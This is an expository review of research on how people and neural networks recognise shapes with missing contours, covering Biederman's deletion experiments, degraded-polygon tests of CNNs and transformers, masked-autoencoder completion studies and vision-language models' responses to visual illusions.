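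For this to work, people must identify each solid quickly from a flat image, and from almost any angle. Biederman proposes that they rely on non-accidental properties, features of the edges in an image that rarely arise through a coincidence of viewpoint. If a line in the image is straight, for example, the edge that produced it is almost certainly straight too, because a curved edge looks straight only from a few special positions. His other four properties are smooth curvature, symmetry, parallelism and cotermination, where two or more edges end at the same point and form a corner, or vertex. Biederman and Bar (1999) contrast non-accidental properties with metric ones, such as an object's proportions, which change as it turns. From a low chair, a tabletop looks much shallower than from above, but its edges are still straight and meet at four corners.

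Vertices help people tell the solids apart. A brick usually shows an inner vertex where three straight edges meet in a Y, which a cylinder lacks. The outline of an object also tends to bend sharply inwards where two solids join, and according to Biederman, people divide the object there. Erasing the corners of a drawing therefore removes much of the evidence about its parts. Erasing the middle of a straight edge should do less harm, because the remaining ends still line up and the viewer can fill in the gap, as relatability would also predict.

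### How people name drawings with parts missing

Biederman reports that he and Thomas Blickle tested this prediction in 1985. They deleted 25, 45 or 65 per cent of the contour from line drawings of 18 objects, either at the vertices or in the middle of the lines. Participants read the names of the objects beforehand, then saw each drawing for 100, 200 or 750 milliseconds and named it.

The position of the gaps affected accuracy most in the hardest condition, with 65 per cent of the contour missing and 100 milliseconds to look. Participants got 46 per cent of these drawings right when the vertices were missing and 69 per cent when the middles of the lines were missing. With less deleted or more time, the position of the gaps made only a slight difference to accuracy. At 750 milliseconds, participants made errors on fewer than 10 per cent of the drawings of either kind, though they still generally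 named a drawing faster when its vertices were intact. Biederman concludes that people can restore missing contour at a vertex as well as along a line, and can do so within a second.

An earlier experiment in the same series, easily confused with this one, had a much more dramatic result. For 35 objects, the experimenters deleted contour so that the remaining pieces lined up in misleading ways. The handle of a cup, for instance, ran smoothly into its rim. They also turned some Y-shaped vertices into L-shaped ones and introduced false symmetries. Biederman calls these drawings "nonrecoverable". The median error rate was 100 per cent, and for most objects even five seconds of viewing didn't help. But these drawings contained false evidence about the object's parts, whereas erasing the vertices only removes some of the true evidence.

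Another comparison suggests that a few intact parts help people more in a brief glimpse than fragments of every part. Biederman and his colleagues either removed whole components from drawings of complex objects or removed the same amount of contour from the middles of the lines. People did better with the few intact components when they saw the drawings for 65 milliseconds, but at 200 milliseconds they responded faster to the drawings with gaps throughout. Biederman argues that filling in the gaps takes time, but once people have done it, they have a fuller match to the object they remember.

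All these drawings had blank gaps, unlike a table partly hidden by a cloth. Biederman and Blickle also made a version in which a visible surface seemed to cover the missing contour. When the remaining pieces showed the parts accurately, an object appeared behind the surface after what they estimated was about half a second. With the misleading pieces, no object appeared. They had no measurements to support this and invited readers to judge for themselves.

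Corners also seem to help people recognise letters. *The role of invariant line junctions in object and visual word recognition* (2009) points out that reading is too recent to have influenced the evolution of the brain, so if readers depend on vertices, they are probably using a mechanism that already served for recognising objects. Lanthier, Risko and colleagues (2009) found that people took 465 milliseconds on average to name an intact letter, 476 when the middles of its lines were missing and 483 when its vertices were missing. As expected, missing vertices slowed people more than missing middles, but only by 7 milliseconds.

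### Drawings that people recognise better from their sides

The best-known argument for corners predates Biederman's theory. In 1954, the psychologist Fred Attneave simplified a drawing of a sleeping cat by drawing straight lines between the points where its outline bent most sharply. According to *The many facets of shape*, people still recognise the cat instantly, and Attneave argued from this that most of the information about a shape lies at the bends. *Evaluating the contribution of shape attributes to recognition* objects that the drawing does not clearly support this conclusion. One difficulty is that Attneave drew the lines as well as the points, so his cat also shows the direction of each stretch of the outline.

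In 1985, John Kennedy and Ramona Domander showed people short pieces of outline from a small number of objects. People did worst when the pieces lay around the sharpest bends, which conflicts with Attneave's argument.

Panis, De Winter and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of fragmented outline versions*, repeated the comparison with 186 everyday objects. Earlier observers had marked the salient points on each outline, which were usually sharp bends. The experimenters showed 15 to 30 per cent of the outline in fragments either around these points or halfway between them. The 202 students had up to five seconds for each picture. On average they identified 62.7 per cent of the objects from fragments between the salient points and 56.0 per cent from fragments around them.

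About a third of the objects were easier to identify from the bends. Panis and colleagues compared the objects with the largest differences in each direction and found that complex outlines with prominent parts tended to be easier to identify from the straighter fragments, while simple, compact outlines were easier from the bends. A second experiment used straight-line versions of the outlines, so each fragment was either a true corner or a straight line. The average advantage for straight fragments shrank to 2 percentage points, with 90 objects easier from the lines and 88 easier from the corners.

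In a third experiment, participants saw only dots. They identified 17 per cent of the objects from dots at the bends, 13 per cent from dots halfway between bends, and 39 per cent from both sets. The positions of the bends were slightly more useful than those of the midpoints, as Attneave would have expected. But people did much better in the experiments with fragments, which suggests that they rely heavily on the direction of the visible edge.

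Two differences in method probably explain much of the conflict with Biederman's result. Panis and colleagues gave people seconds, while Biederman gave them a fraction of a second. Panis and colleagues also used outlines with no lines inside them. Such outlines have no Y-shaped vertices, which people need, according to Biederman's theory, to tell a brick from a cylinder. Corners may matter less when they don't show what kind of solid a person is looking at.

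Bends do seem to be enough for some abstract shapes. In a task reported in *Shape recognition*, people matched fragments to unfamiliar, smoothly curved shapes. Dots at the outward bends worked as well as longer pieces of contour, but for other parts of the outline, people needed longer pieces to do better. Dickinson, Bell and Badcock (2013), in *Near Their Thresholds for Detection, Shapes Are Discriminated by the Angular Separation*, found that people could distinguish two nearly circular shapes just from the angle between neighbouring corners, measured from the centre. People's reliance on corners varies with the kind of shape, the viewing time and whether they have to name an object or match a pattern, so there isn't a single human preference to compare a network with.

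### The test with damaged polygons

Tang and Ley, in *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* (2023), adapted Biederman's deletion experiment for networks. Their program generated 1.26 million black outlines of regular polygons on a white background, varying in size, position and rotation. It erased between 10 and 70 per cent of each perimeter, either around the corners or in the middle of the sides. (They give the number of shape categories as seven, but name and report results for only six, from triangles to octagons.)

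The program erased contour by placing a white circle over each corner, or over the midpoint of each side. For a polygon with *N* sides and perimeter *P*, the radius needed to remove a proportion *p* of the perimeter is

*r* = *pP*/(2*N*)

Each circle removes a length of 2*r*, so *N* circles remove *pP*. For a square tabletop with 100-pixel sides, removing half the perimeter with four circles requires a radius of 0.5 × 400/(2 × 4), or 25 pixels. With the circles at the midpoints, each side has a 50-pixel gap in the middle, and each corner remains as an L with two 25-pixel arms. With the circles at the corners, a 50-pixel line remains in the middle of each side. Half of every side is visible in both versions, so the support ratio is the same.

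The gaps differ in width, though. When a mid-side is missing, the nearest visible ends are 50 pixels apart. When a corner is missing, each visible end is 25 pixels from the right-angled corner, so the ends are only about 35 pixels apart in a straight line. If a network handles wide gaps worse than narrow ones, it will do better with the corners missing even if it relies no more on sides than on corners.

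Tang and Ley tested four networks already trained on ImageNet: two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which divides an image into patches and combines information within and between them using simpler layers. They fine-tuned all four to classify polygons without gaps, and the networks classified new examples of these polygons with over 99.7 per cent accuracy.

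The percentages below are ResNet-18's accuracy averaged over the six shapes, for removal levels of 30 per cent and above, where results are available for each shape. The last two columns are for a second ResNet-18, which was trained on fractals instead of photographs before learning the polygons. Guessing would give about 16.7 per cent.

| Perimeter removed | ImageNet, mid-sides missing | ImageNet, corners missing | Fractals, mid-sides missing | Fractals, corners missing |
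|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60.2 | 91.3 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| 40% | 37.1 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 83.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 72.1 |
| 60% | 22.1 | 19.4 | 21.7 | 90.8 |
| 70% | 17.6 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 71.3 |

At 30 per cent removal, the ImageNet network was 31 percentage points more accurate with the corners missing than with the mid-sides missing. Almost all of this difference comes from two shapes, so it may not reflect a strong reliance on sides. With the mid-sides missing, the network classified 0.2 per cent of hexagons and 0.9 per cent of heptagons correctly, compared with 87 and 94 per cent when the corners were missing. For pentagons and octagons, it did better with the mid-sides missing. It got every octagon right in that condition, so it was probably labelling the hexagons and heptagons as octagons too.

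The difference shrank to 4 points at 50 per cent and reversed slightly at 60 per cent. These later figures are weak evidence about corners or sides, because the networks increasingly gave the same answer whatever the picture. At 60 per cent, for example, ResNet-18 classified every triangle correctly in both conditions but almost no pentagons, hexagons, heptagons or octagons. A network could get every triangle right by answering "triangle" to most pictures, even if it couldn't recognise triangles.

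ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer also did worse with the mid-sides missing, but the vision transformer did about equally well in both conditions. It can compare distant patches directly, which might make the position of a gap matter less. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers also fine-tuned the transformer with different settings from the ResNets, including a learning rate ten times smaller.

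The fractal results are easier to interpret, because the two ResNet-18s have the same design. Fractal pretraining used images that a computer had drawn from mathematical formulae, and the network learned to sort them by the range in which the formula's parameters fell. After this training, its accuracy on polygons with 60 per cent of the perimeter missing at the corners was 91 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the ImageNet version. With the mid-sides missing, both versions scored about 22 per cent. (The paper's introduction reports the effect of fractals the other way round, but its results section and its figures for each shape agree with the table above.)

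Tang and Ley suggest that the network learned to rely on lines because these fractals contain many straight lines and symmetries but few complex vertices. Changing the images used in early training changed the accuracy by more than 70 points, which supports the view that a network's preference for certain fragments comes largely from its training. Tang and Ley conclude that fractals made networks less like people, so the result doesn't support the stronger claim that training will make the two alike.

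Even the fractal network was erratic. It classified no octagons correctly when 30 or 40 per cent of the perimeter was missing at the corners, but got 84 per cent of them right when 60 per cent was missing. A network that had inferred the missing corners would be unlikely to improve as more of the outline disappeared.

### Whether the polygons and the drawings are comparable

Tang and Ley describe their networks' reliance on sides as the opposite of human behaviour. Their human data come from Biederman's 100-millisecond condition, in which the position of the gaps affected accuracy most. At 750 milliseconds, his participants made few errors with either kind of drawing. A network has no comparable time limit, so there is no obvious reason to compare it with people who had 100 milliseconds rather than longer.

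The pictures differ too. Biederman's participants saw drawings of objects with several parts, and his theory predicts that corners matter because they help identify those parts. A hexagon is a single flat shape, so this reason doesn't apply. Tang and Ley acknowledge that they used different shapes and no time limit. They state that people can recognise heavily damaged polygons of both kinds, which is plausible, but they did not show their polygons to anyone, so they have no measurements of how accurately or how fast people recognise them.

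The other human experiments don't settle what people would do with the polygons. Panis and colleagues found that simple, compact outlines were easier to identify from their bends, which suggests that people would do better when a polygon's corners were visible. But when they used straight-line figures, the advantage was split almost equally between corners and sides. They had also left out very simple outlines such as squares, because many names would fit them.

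A regular polygon is also so repetitive that an observer can work out the shape from either set of fragments. Extending the visible sides until they meet restores missing corners exactly, and connecting the corners restores missing mid-sides. Tang and Ley follow Biederman in calling their two conditions "recoverable" and "non-recoverable", but a polygon without corners is recoverable in the ordinary sense, and Biederman found that people could still name objects whose vertices he had erased.

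A person or network could do well on this test without completing the shape. In both versions, the number of separate pieces equals the number of sides, so counting the pieces gives the right answer. A single visible corner is also enough, because its angle is 90 degrees in a square and 120 degrees in a regular hexagon.

The networks' failures are still striking, because the pictures contained enough information for any of these methods to work. ResNet-18 classified whole hexagons almost perfectly but failed on nearly every hexagon with a gap in each side, although all six corners remained. It had evidently not learned to count corners or measure their angles in a way that worked with broken lines. This fits the sceptical view that such networks rely on local features that happen to be enough for classifying the training images.

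But the network may have failed because the lines were broken, rather than because particular parts were missing. It had not been trained on any polygon with gaps in its outline, and networks can fail when an experimenter changes something as minor as the colour of a line. An experimenter could test this by removing the same 30 per cent of the perimeter in many tiny gaps spread evenly around it. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the broken lines rather than the missing mid-sides.

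### Later tests

Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested more networks on a similar task, but removed only the middles of the sides. They left the existing weights of nine convolutional networks unchanged and trained a new final layer to classify whole polygons with 3 to 12 sides. Then they removed between 10 and 90 per cent of each side.

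Every network became much less accurate at the first step, when nine tenths of each side was still visible. Most stayed above the 10 per cent expected from guessing until the gaps exceeded 20 or 30 per cent, then declined quickly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks depended on local features and did not show closure.

The early drop is consistent with ResNet-18's poor performance when mid-sides were missing. However, it doesn't measure completion alone, because several of the networks were poor at recognising the whole shapes. Two scored between 40 and 50 per cent on the complete polygons used for training, and only two reached about 90 per cent. Only the final layer was trained on polygons, so some networks may have lacked suitable features for telling a nonagon from a decagon even when every side was intact. The study also had no condition with missing corners and no human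 participants, so it can't show whether people and networks rely on different fragments.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a version of Tang and Ley's comparison that uses human participants or the larger models of 2025 and 2026. Their result comes from a few networks that were small even by 2023 standards. A current vision-language model might behave quite differently, especially if it can describe and count the fragments before it answers.

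In the closest recent work, *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026), a model drew the missing edge of a shape instead of naming the shape. The figures were like the Kanizsa square, with missing boundaries that were straight or curved inwards or outwards. One version of the model had adapted to natural images and another to texforms, which are distorted images that keep an object's texture and rough form but that people usually can't identify. Over 20 figures, the first version drew edges about 4 pixels from the correct position on average, and the second about 6 pixels. The model always had the corners to work from, so the experiment has no equivalent of the table with napkins on it.

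## Whether networks fill in missing edges or only recognise the fragments

A network could name a broken hexagon by counting the pieces of its outline, without representing any of the missing sides. The same ambiguity arises with photographs. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, describe how VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, classified a photograph of a lion behind the bars of a cage. It ranked "lion" first, with a probability of 0.777. When the photograph also had four wider black bars across it, the probability fell to 0.002 and "lion" dropped to 75th place. The network may have joined up the lion's outline across the thin bars, or it may have recognised the lion from a visible piece of the face. Its failure with the wide bars doesn't show which, because they hide more of both the face and the outline.

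Error rates have the same weakness. *Evaluating CNNs on the Gestalt Principle of Closure* (2019) reports that convolutional networks trained on a task in which the positions of objects mattered made fewer errors on test pictures altered in unfamiliar ways, and attributes this to closure. Many other strategies could also produce that result.

To show that a network fills in an edge, an experimenter needs evidence about the gap itself. The experimenter can put faint marks in the gap and check whether they affect the network's answer, or compare the network's internal activations for the fragments with those for the whole shape. Some networks can also draw the missing part, so the experimenter can inspect it. Each test needs a control picture in which the same fragments are turned or shifted out of line. If the control gives the same result, the alignment of the edges did not affect it, and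 the network was not completing the shape as people do.

### Looking for an edge inside the gap

Baker and colleagues used fat and thin Kanizsa squares like those that Hadad and colleagues showed to children. They took AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and replaced its final layer with a single unit to decide between "fat" and "thin". They then trained only the connections to that unit, using 22,000 pictures in which a real curved line joined the discs. The network misclassified 2.7 per cent of another 2,128 such pictures.

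It also learned to tell fat from thin well enough to classify squares without the lines. Its score does not show how it did this, so Baker and colleagues used a technique from research on human vision called the classification image. They covered each test picture with random speckle and lowered the contrast of the shape until the network was right about 75 per cent of the time. At that level, the speckle changes some of the answers. Some pictures happen to have dark specks where the side of a fat square would run, and an observer that relies on that part of the picture will be more likely to answer "fat". The researchers correlated each pixel's brightness with the network's output over 100,000 pictures to map the places that influenced it.

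Gold and colleagues made similar maps for people in 2000 and found that the blank stretches between the discs influenced people's answers. AlexNet's map included those stretches when the pictures contained real lines, but when the lines were missing, only the discs had any visible influence. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the orientation of each disc and represented no contour between the discs. Its training should have encouraged it to use that space, because every training picture had a line there.

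The technique assumes that an observer combines evidence from different pixels roughly linearly. Deep networks don't, but preliminary analyses without this assumption gave similar results. People also saw each picture for only half a second. With more time, they might have judged the discs too, though Baker and colleagues think this unlikely because the illusory edges are so strong. A larger problem is that the paper's title generalises from an experiment on one network. Baker and colleagues suggest that learning completion may have helped this network little on ImageNet, where the labelled object is seldom covered. They also say that networks might complete objects behind a cover without forming illusory contours.

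### Comparing the fragments with the whole

Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019; journal version 2021) called Baker's claim "too strong" in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*. They argued that a map of influential pixels describes the image, but a network may represent a completed shape only in its later layers, in a form that doesn't correspond to any location in the image. They cited evidence that this happens in people, where inferred contours seem to affect high-level representations without being added to the low-level picture.

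They therefore looked at activations directly, in a convolutional network called Inception. It had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and received no training on the test figures. Each test used a complete triangle, the three corners of a triangle in their proper positions ("aligned"), and the same corners with each one rotated on the spot ("disordered"). The measure of closure was

*C* = *s*(aligned, complete) − *s*(disordered, complete)

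Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the network's activations for two pictures, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the aligned corners had a similarity of 0.8 to the complete triangle and the disordered corners 0.7, *C* would be 0.1. Kim and colleagues always showed the complete triangle at a different angle and position from the fragments, so that the aligned corners would overlap it no more than the disordered ones did.

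The average over 768 sets of pictures was above zero, and it rose as more of each side was visible. The visible pieces at each corner ranged from 3 to 29 pixels on 116-pixel sides, giving support ratios of about 0.05 to 0.50. Human completion also strengthens over this range.

The closure effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues trained the same network on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. The effect was weak in an untrained network and in one trained on real photographs with randomly assigned labels. Of two small networks with matched performance, the convolutional one showed closure and the one without local filters didn't. The structure of photographs and the design of the network both seem to contribute.

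This is good evidence that a network trained only to label photographs is sensitive to whether corners line up, but weaker evidence that it fills in the sides. Three corners that open towards a common centre occur in the complete triangle and in the aligned fragments, but not in the disordered ones, so a network that represented only this arrangement would score above zero. As a check, Kim and colleagues trained small networks to give one answer to complete and aligned triangles and another to disordered ones. This task doesn't require filling in, yet the networks produced the same rising curve.

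The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Inception's later layers might represent aligned corners as triangle-like even if no part of the network represents an edge in the gap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their network would probably fail Baker's test, but they would still call what they found "functional" filling-in. That term is reasonable if completion means treating fragments as a whole, but not if it means locating a hidden edge, as people did in the dot experiment.

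It is also unclear which human ability the triangles test. No visible shape covers the gaps, and corners on blank paper produce at most a faint illusory edge. Kim and colleagues classed the display first as an illusory figure and later as amodal completion behind an invisible cover.

### Grouping that appears only at the end

Before filling in a gap, an observer has to group the pieces on either side of it. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested grouping in 16 networks, using figures for which psychologists had already measured it in people. For example, people find the odd one out among diagonal lines faster when adding the same extra lines to every diagonal turns some of them into triangles. The added lines don't help by themselves, so the gain must come from how they combine with the diagonals.

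Networks have no reaction times to compare, so Biscione and Bowers measured the distance between a network's activations for two different pictures, and tested whether adding identical elements to both pictures increased it. With simple dot patterns, the added dots increased the distance in the output layer of every label-trained convolutional network they tested, at least when the dots created a difference in spacing or made three dots line up. In the middle layers, the same dots reduced the distance.

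The results for line figures were less human-like. Of the five sets that help people most, three helped all the networks trained on labels, and the other two helped only three networks. Across all 17 sets, no network's results correlated significantly with people's. Most of the networks did equally well when the added lines produced an unfamiliar shape, so familiarity with triangles did not explain the results.

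People are thought to group the parts of a scene before they recognise the objects in it, so grouping that appears only where a network produces its labels suggests a different process. The small convolutional network tested by Kim and colleagues also showed closure only just before the output, though Inception showed it in all eleven layers tested. The results also depend on the measure used. When Biscione and Bowers repeated their analysis with cosine similarity, as Kim and colleagues had used, the effects shrank and some reversed.

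Zhang and colleagues, whose networks lost accuracy when polygons had even small gaps, studied the subject again in *Finding Closure* (2024). *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* lists that paper among several studies in which networks' Gestalt-like responses vary considerably with the network, the pictures and the measure.

### Shapes with something in front of them

In all these tests the gaps were blank. Two other studies used partly covered shapes, which are closer to the table under its cloth.

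*What do we see behind an occluder?* measured how alike displays looked to people by timing their searches for an odd item among others. It compared partly covered shapes with complete shapes in which the previously hidden part either matched the visible part, for instance by having the same curved corners, or didn't. To people, the covered shapes looked more like the matching ones. Networks trained to categorise objects gave the same result for curved and straight corners, but not when the shapes differed in being symmetrical or irregular. The researchers conclude that networks extrapolate simple hidden contours but not complex ones.

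The positive half of that conclusion needs some caution. A covered shape whose visible corners are curved might resemble an all-curved shape because both show only curved corners, even if the network has inferred nothing behind the cover. The negative half is more informative because it shows a difference between networks and people on the same displays.

A stricter test is whether completion happens even when it makes a task harder. If a square touches a disc with a bite out of it so that the square seems to cover the bite, people see a whole disc. Ronald Rensink and James Enns showed in 1998 that people are then slow to find the bitten disc among whole ones. A system that only registered the visible pieces would find it easily. *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, applied four standard human tests of amodal completion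 to a model of visual search built on VGG16, a close relative of the network in the lion example. Neither the model nor a fine-tuned version with a recurrent layer completed covered objects automatically. Since both versions share a convolutional design from 2014, the result may not extend to newer networks.

### Networks that paint the missing part

Masked autoencoders provide more direct evidence because they produce a picture of what they infer. In most of these experiments they are transformers, so they contain attention heads, which determine how much each image patch draws on every other patch.

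Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, first coloured each position in an image according to the activity of a selected attention head. The Kanizsa triangle differed in colour from its background when the three notched discs faced one another, but not when they were turned out of line. Along a curve made of dots, the blank spaces had almost the same colour as the dots. Both patterns are what filling-in would produce, and the misaligned discs are the right control. But these are example images from selected heads, with no count of how often the effect occurs.

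Tianqin Li's group at Carnegie Mellon then hid part of a figure and examined what the model painted there, in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, published in October 2026. When the hidden part lay between two halves of a straight line, the model usually painted a coherent line across it. When one half was shifted sideways, the model often painted something blurred or displaced, and relatability also rules out joining halves placed this way.

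A model could continue a straight line by extending the nearest pixels, so the researchers tested whether more distant parts of the picture also affected what it painted. They changed only those parts and kept everything near the hidden patch the same. In one display, the mask hid one dot in a mirror-symmetric pattern. When the researchers moved the hidden dot's mirror partner by up to 12 pixels, the dot the model painted moved too. The painted dot became fainter if they removed the partner or broke the symmetry of the other dots. In another display, the mask hid one segment of a contour made of separate segments. Rotating five distant segments changed the painted segment, often making it weaker or more diffuse, although its two neighbours had not moved.

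The model must have used distant context in these examples, which a purely local rule could not do. It is less certain how reliably it does so, because the evidence for each effect is a few illustrated layouts rather than an average over many. Not every distant change mattered. The model still painted a contour across a 96-pixel gap when the researchers added up to a dozen other gaps elsewhere in the outline, and the number of gaps had no simple relation to the strength of the result.

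#### What scrambled training images do to completion

The study's strongest numerical evidence comes from changing the training images. The researchers took a trained masked autoencoder and continued training one copy on 100,000 photographs and another on scrambled versions of the same photographs (the texforms mentioned earlier). After 500 passes through these images, the researchers tested how both copies filled the gaps in the 20 Kanizsa-type figures.

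The researchers scored the painted edges with a measure called F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous edges. Let *P* be the share of painted edge pixels that lie within two pixels of the correct contour, and *R* the share of the correct contour that has a painted edge within two pixels. Then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A model that recovered 80 per cent of the contour, but put only 40 per cent of its painted edges in the right place, would score about 0.53. The copy trained on photographs averaged 0.516, while the texform copy averaged 0.263, about half that, and its edges were less than a third as strong.

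Scrambling the training images damaged completion more for some shapes than for others. In a series of figures with discs of the same size, both copies recovered the whole contour when the sides were straight. When the sides bulged strongly outward, the photograph copy still recovered all of it, but the texform copy recovered only 31 per cent. The photograph copy was still far from exact, and when the sides curved strongly inward it added edges that didn't belong. The figures were also fairly easy by human standards. The gap was always 48 pixels and the disc radius ranged from 24 to 42, which gives support ratios of roughly 0.50 to 0.64. The front of the table, with a ratio of 0.30, would be harder.

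The task also differs from seeing a Kanizsa square because the mask hides the region to be filled in. A person looking at the square sees that the paper between the discs is blank and perceives an edge there anyway. The autoencoder never receives the hidden patches and only has to work out what they probably contain. In that respect, the test is closer to the covered table.

#### When continuation and symmetry disagree

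The researchers also used two figures from Carrigan and colleagues, a cross and a circle with lobes, in which continuing the visible edges gives one hidden shape and symmetry gives another. They measured the pixel-by-pixel error between the model's painting and each version, over 72 variants of each figure.

| Figure | Training | Error against the continued edge | Error against the symmetrical shape |
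|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original model | 0.2245 | 0.0496 |
| Cross | Further photographs | 0.2690 | 0.0731 |
| Cross | Further texforms | 0.0074 | 0.2468 |
| Lobed circle | Original model | 0.0735 | 0.0504 |
| Lobed circle | Further photographs | 0.0617 | 0.0666 |
| Lobed circle | Further texforms | 0.0218 | 0.1224 |

With the cross, the original model and the photograph copy painted the missing arm, while the texform copy left it out. Preferences were weaker for the lobed circle, but texforms shifted them in the same direction. The researchers interpret this as visual experience changing the balance between local and global information.

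Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Continuing the edge in the cross leaves no arm, so most of the disputed area is plain background. A model that had become worse at painting any structure would also leave that area plain, and so match the continued edge very closely. The weaker edges in the Kanizsa figures suggest that the texform copy had lost some of its ability to paint structure.

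The cross also complicates the comparison with people. The model with more natural experience was the one that departed from the local rule. It filled in a symmetrical shape in full detail, whereas people tend only to guess at that shape.

Swapping parts between the two copies showed that the change affected both halves of the network. An autoencoder has an encoder, which processes the visible patches, and a decoder, which fills in the hidden ones. On a scale from −1 (continued edge) to +1 (symmetrical shape), the intact photograph copy averaged +0.83 on the cross. Replacing its decoder with the texform copy's lowered the score to −0.59, and replacing its encoder lowered it to −0.97. Some of each drop may have come from a mismatch between the swapped halves.

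Each copy was trained only once, so the reported spread describes differences between figures, not between training runs. Because the original model had already learned from natural images, the experiment can show how further training changes completion, but not how completion first arises.

### Finding the parts of a network that respond to alignment

If completion is a process inside a network, removing the components responsible should stop it. The Carnegie Mellon group ranked the 128 attention heads in the decoder of the photograph copy by how much each seemed to contribute to joining aligned contours. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads and measured the error on 40 new contours. (The values are mean squared errors in thousandths.)

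With every head working, the error was 56.0. It rose to 60.4 without the top head, 74.4 without the top eight and 80.7 without the top 32. With all the heads working but the segments out of line, the error was 81.7, so removing the top 32 heads, a quarter of the total, eliminated nearly all the advantage of alignment. The researchers acknowledge that this may also have damaged the model's painting in general. In a separate test on curved Kanizsa squares, removing the heads with the largest effects generally did more harm than removing the same number at random, but the researchers had chosen and tested those heads on the same figures.

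None of the 16 most important heads for joining contour segments was among the 16 most important for placing the edges of a Kanizsa square. This gives little support to the idea of a single completion mechanism, but the two tests also used different masks and scores.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, searched seven vision transformers for attention heads that follow an outline from one patch to the next. The transformers had been trained in several ways, and included a masked autoencoder and networks trained on labels. The researchers gradually slid one patch of a blob's outline out of line and measured how strongly its neighbours attended to it. Some heads attended most when the outline was continuous, and less the further the patch had moved. As a control, they rotated the patch, which keeps its content but breaks the outline. Broadly the same heads responded to blobs,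 open curves and objects from photographs, and most of them were in the first four layers.

These heads seem to help the network group patches that belong to the same object. The researchers fitted a decoder to classify whether two patches came from the same blob or from two identical ones, and it was more accurate with intact outlines than with scrambled ones. Disabling the five heads most sensitive to continuity often reduced its accuracy more for intact outlines than for scrambled ones. But the decoder was also well above chance on scrambled blobs, so the networks rely heavily on other cues, such as how close together two patches are.

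The outlines in this experiment had no gaps, so the results are evidence of contour integration, which completion may build on, and not of filling in. They still qualify the finding that grouping appears only at a network's output. Biscione and Bowers measured distances between activations for whole images, which could miss the activity of a few specialised heads in early layers.

A single attention head can also change which of two competing completions a network produces. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) used darts, which are four-sided, notched shapes like arrowheads. They masked the notch and had a transformer called BEiT fill in the hidden patches by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of image pieces. BEiT could either restore the notch or turn the dart into a solid triangle. Across 10,000 darts, it tended to produce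 the triangle. People would make a similar mistake about a table if its cloth hid a notch in the edge.

Arnold and Gröbner traced each head's contribution and found that one in the first layer pushed weakly towards the triangle, while others in later layers pushed in both directions. The network's overall output clearly favoured one answer only in the last layer. Reducing the early head's output to 30 per cent of its normal strength moved BEiT's predictions towards the notch. This is better evidence that the head influences the predictions than a correlation would be, though it concerns one network and one kind of shape.

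The triangle is also the more convex shape, and Arnold and Gröbner say the early head produces a general preference for seeing convex regions as objects. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests that any such preference in BEiT is modest. The researchers fitted decoders to separate objects from backgrounds in photographs, then applied them to pictures in which only the curve of a boundary distinguished the two sides. The decoders for two versions of BEiT were right 63 and 66 per cent of the time, while decoders fitted to the curved boundaries themselves reached 94 and 96 per cent. BEiT's activations evidently encode which way the boundary curves, but the activity that marks an object in a photograph depends only weakly on that direction.

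### Asking a model whether it sees a triangle

Researchers can ask a vision-language model what an image shows, but its training data almost certainly include the Kanizsa triangle and descriptions of what people see in it. The model might therefore report a triangle because it has recognised a famous picture.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate the two explanations with new drawings of 25 illusions. Each had a control version without the arrangement that produces the illusion. For the Kanizsa triangle, the control had the same three notched discs with the notches facing outward, so no edges lined up. Watanabe showed the pictures to two current Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without reasoning enabled. They gave 460,800 one-word answers in total.

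The "ladder" is a series of eight prompts, or rungs, about the same picture. The lowest rung states something false about the picture and then asks how it looks. The second asks a neutral question, the third warns the model not to be fooled, and the fourth asks what is physically there. The fifth tells the model that the picture is an illusion, the sixth what kind, the seventh its name, and the eighth the true answer, but all four still ask how the picture looks.

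Across all the illusions, the models gave the illusory answer in 0.4 to 13 per cent of cases when asked for the physical facts, and in 71 to 89 per cent when told the truth and then asked how things looked. This difference resembles human experience, since people still see an illusion when they know it is one. But the models also reported a triangle in 90 to 100 per cent of their answers to the Kanizsa control, where the edges don't line up.

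Watanabe measured how much an answer depends on the picture by subtracting the share of illusory answers to the control from the share for the real illusion. The result is near 1 when the answer depends almost entirely on the arrangement that produces the illusion, and near 0 when the arrangement makes no difference. The table gives this measure for the Kanizsa triangle and for the Ehrenstein figure, in which lines radiate from a blank centre that people see as a bright disc.

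| Figure and question | Haiku | Haiku with reasoning | Sonnet | Sonnet with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanizsa, neutral | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Kanizsa, told the truth | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Ehrenstein, neutral | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Ehrenstein, told the truth | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

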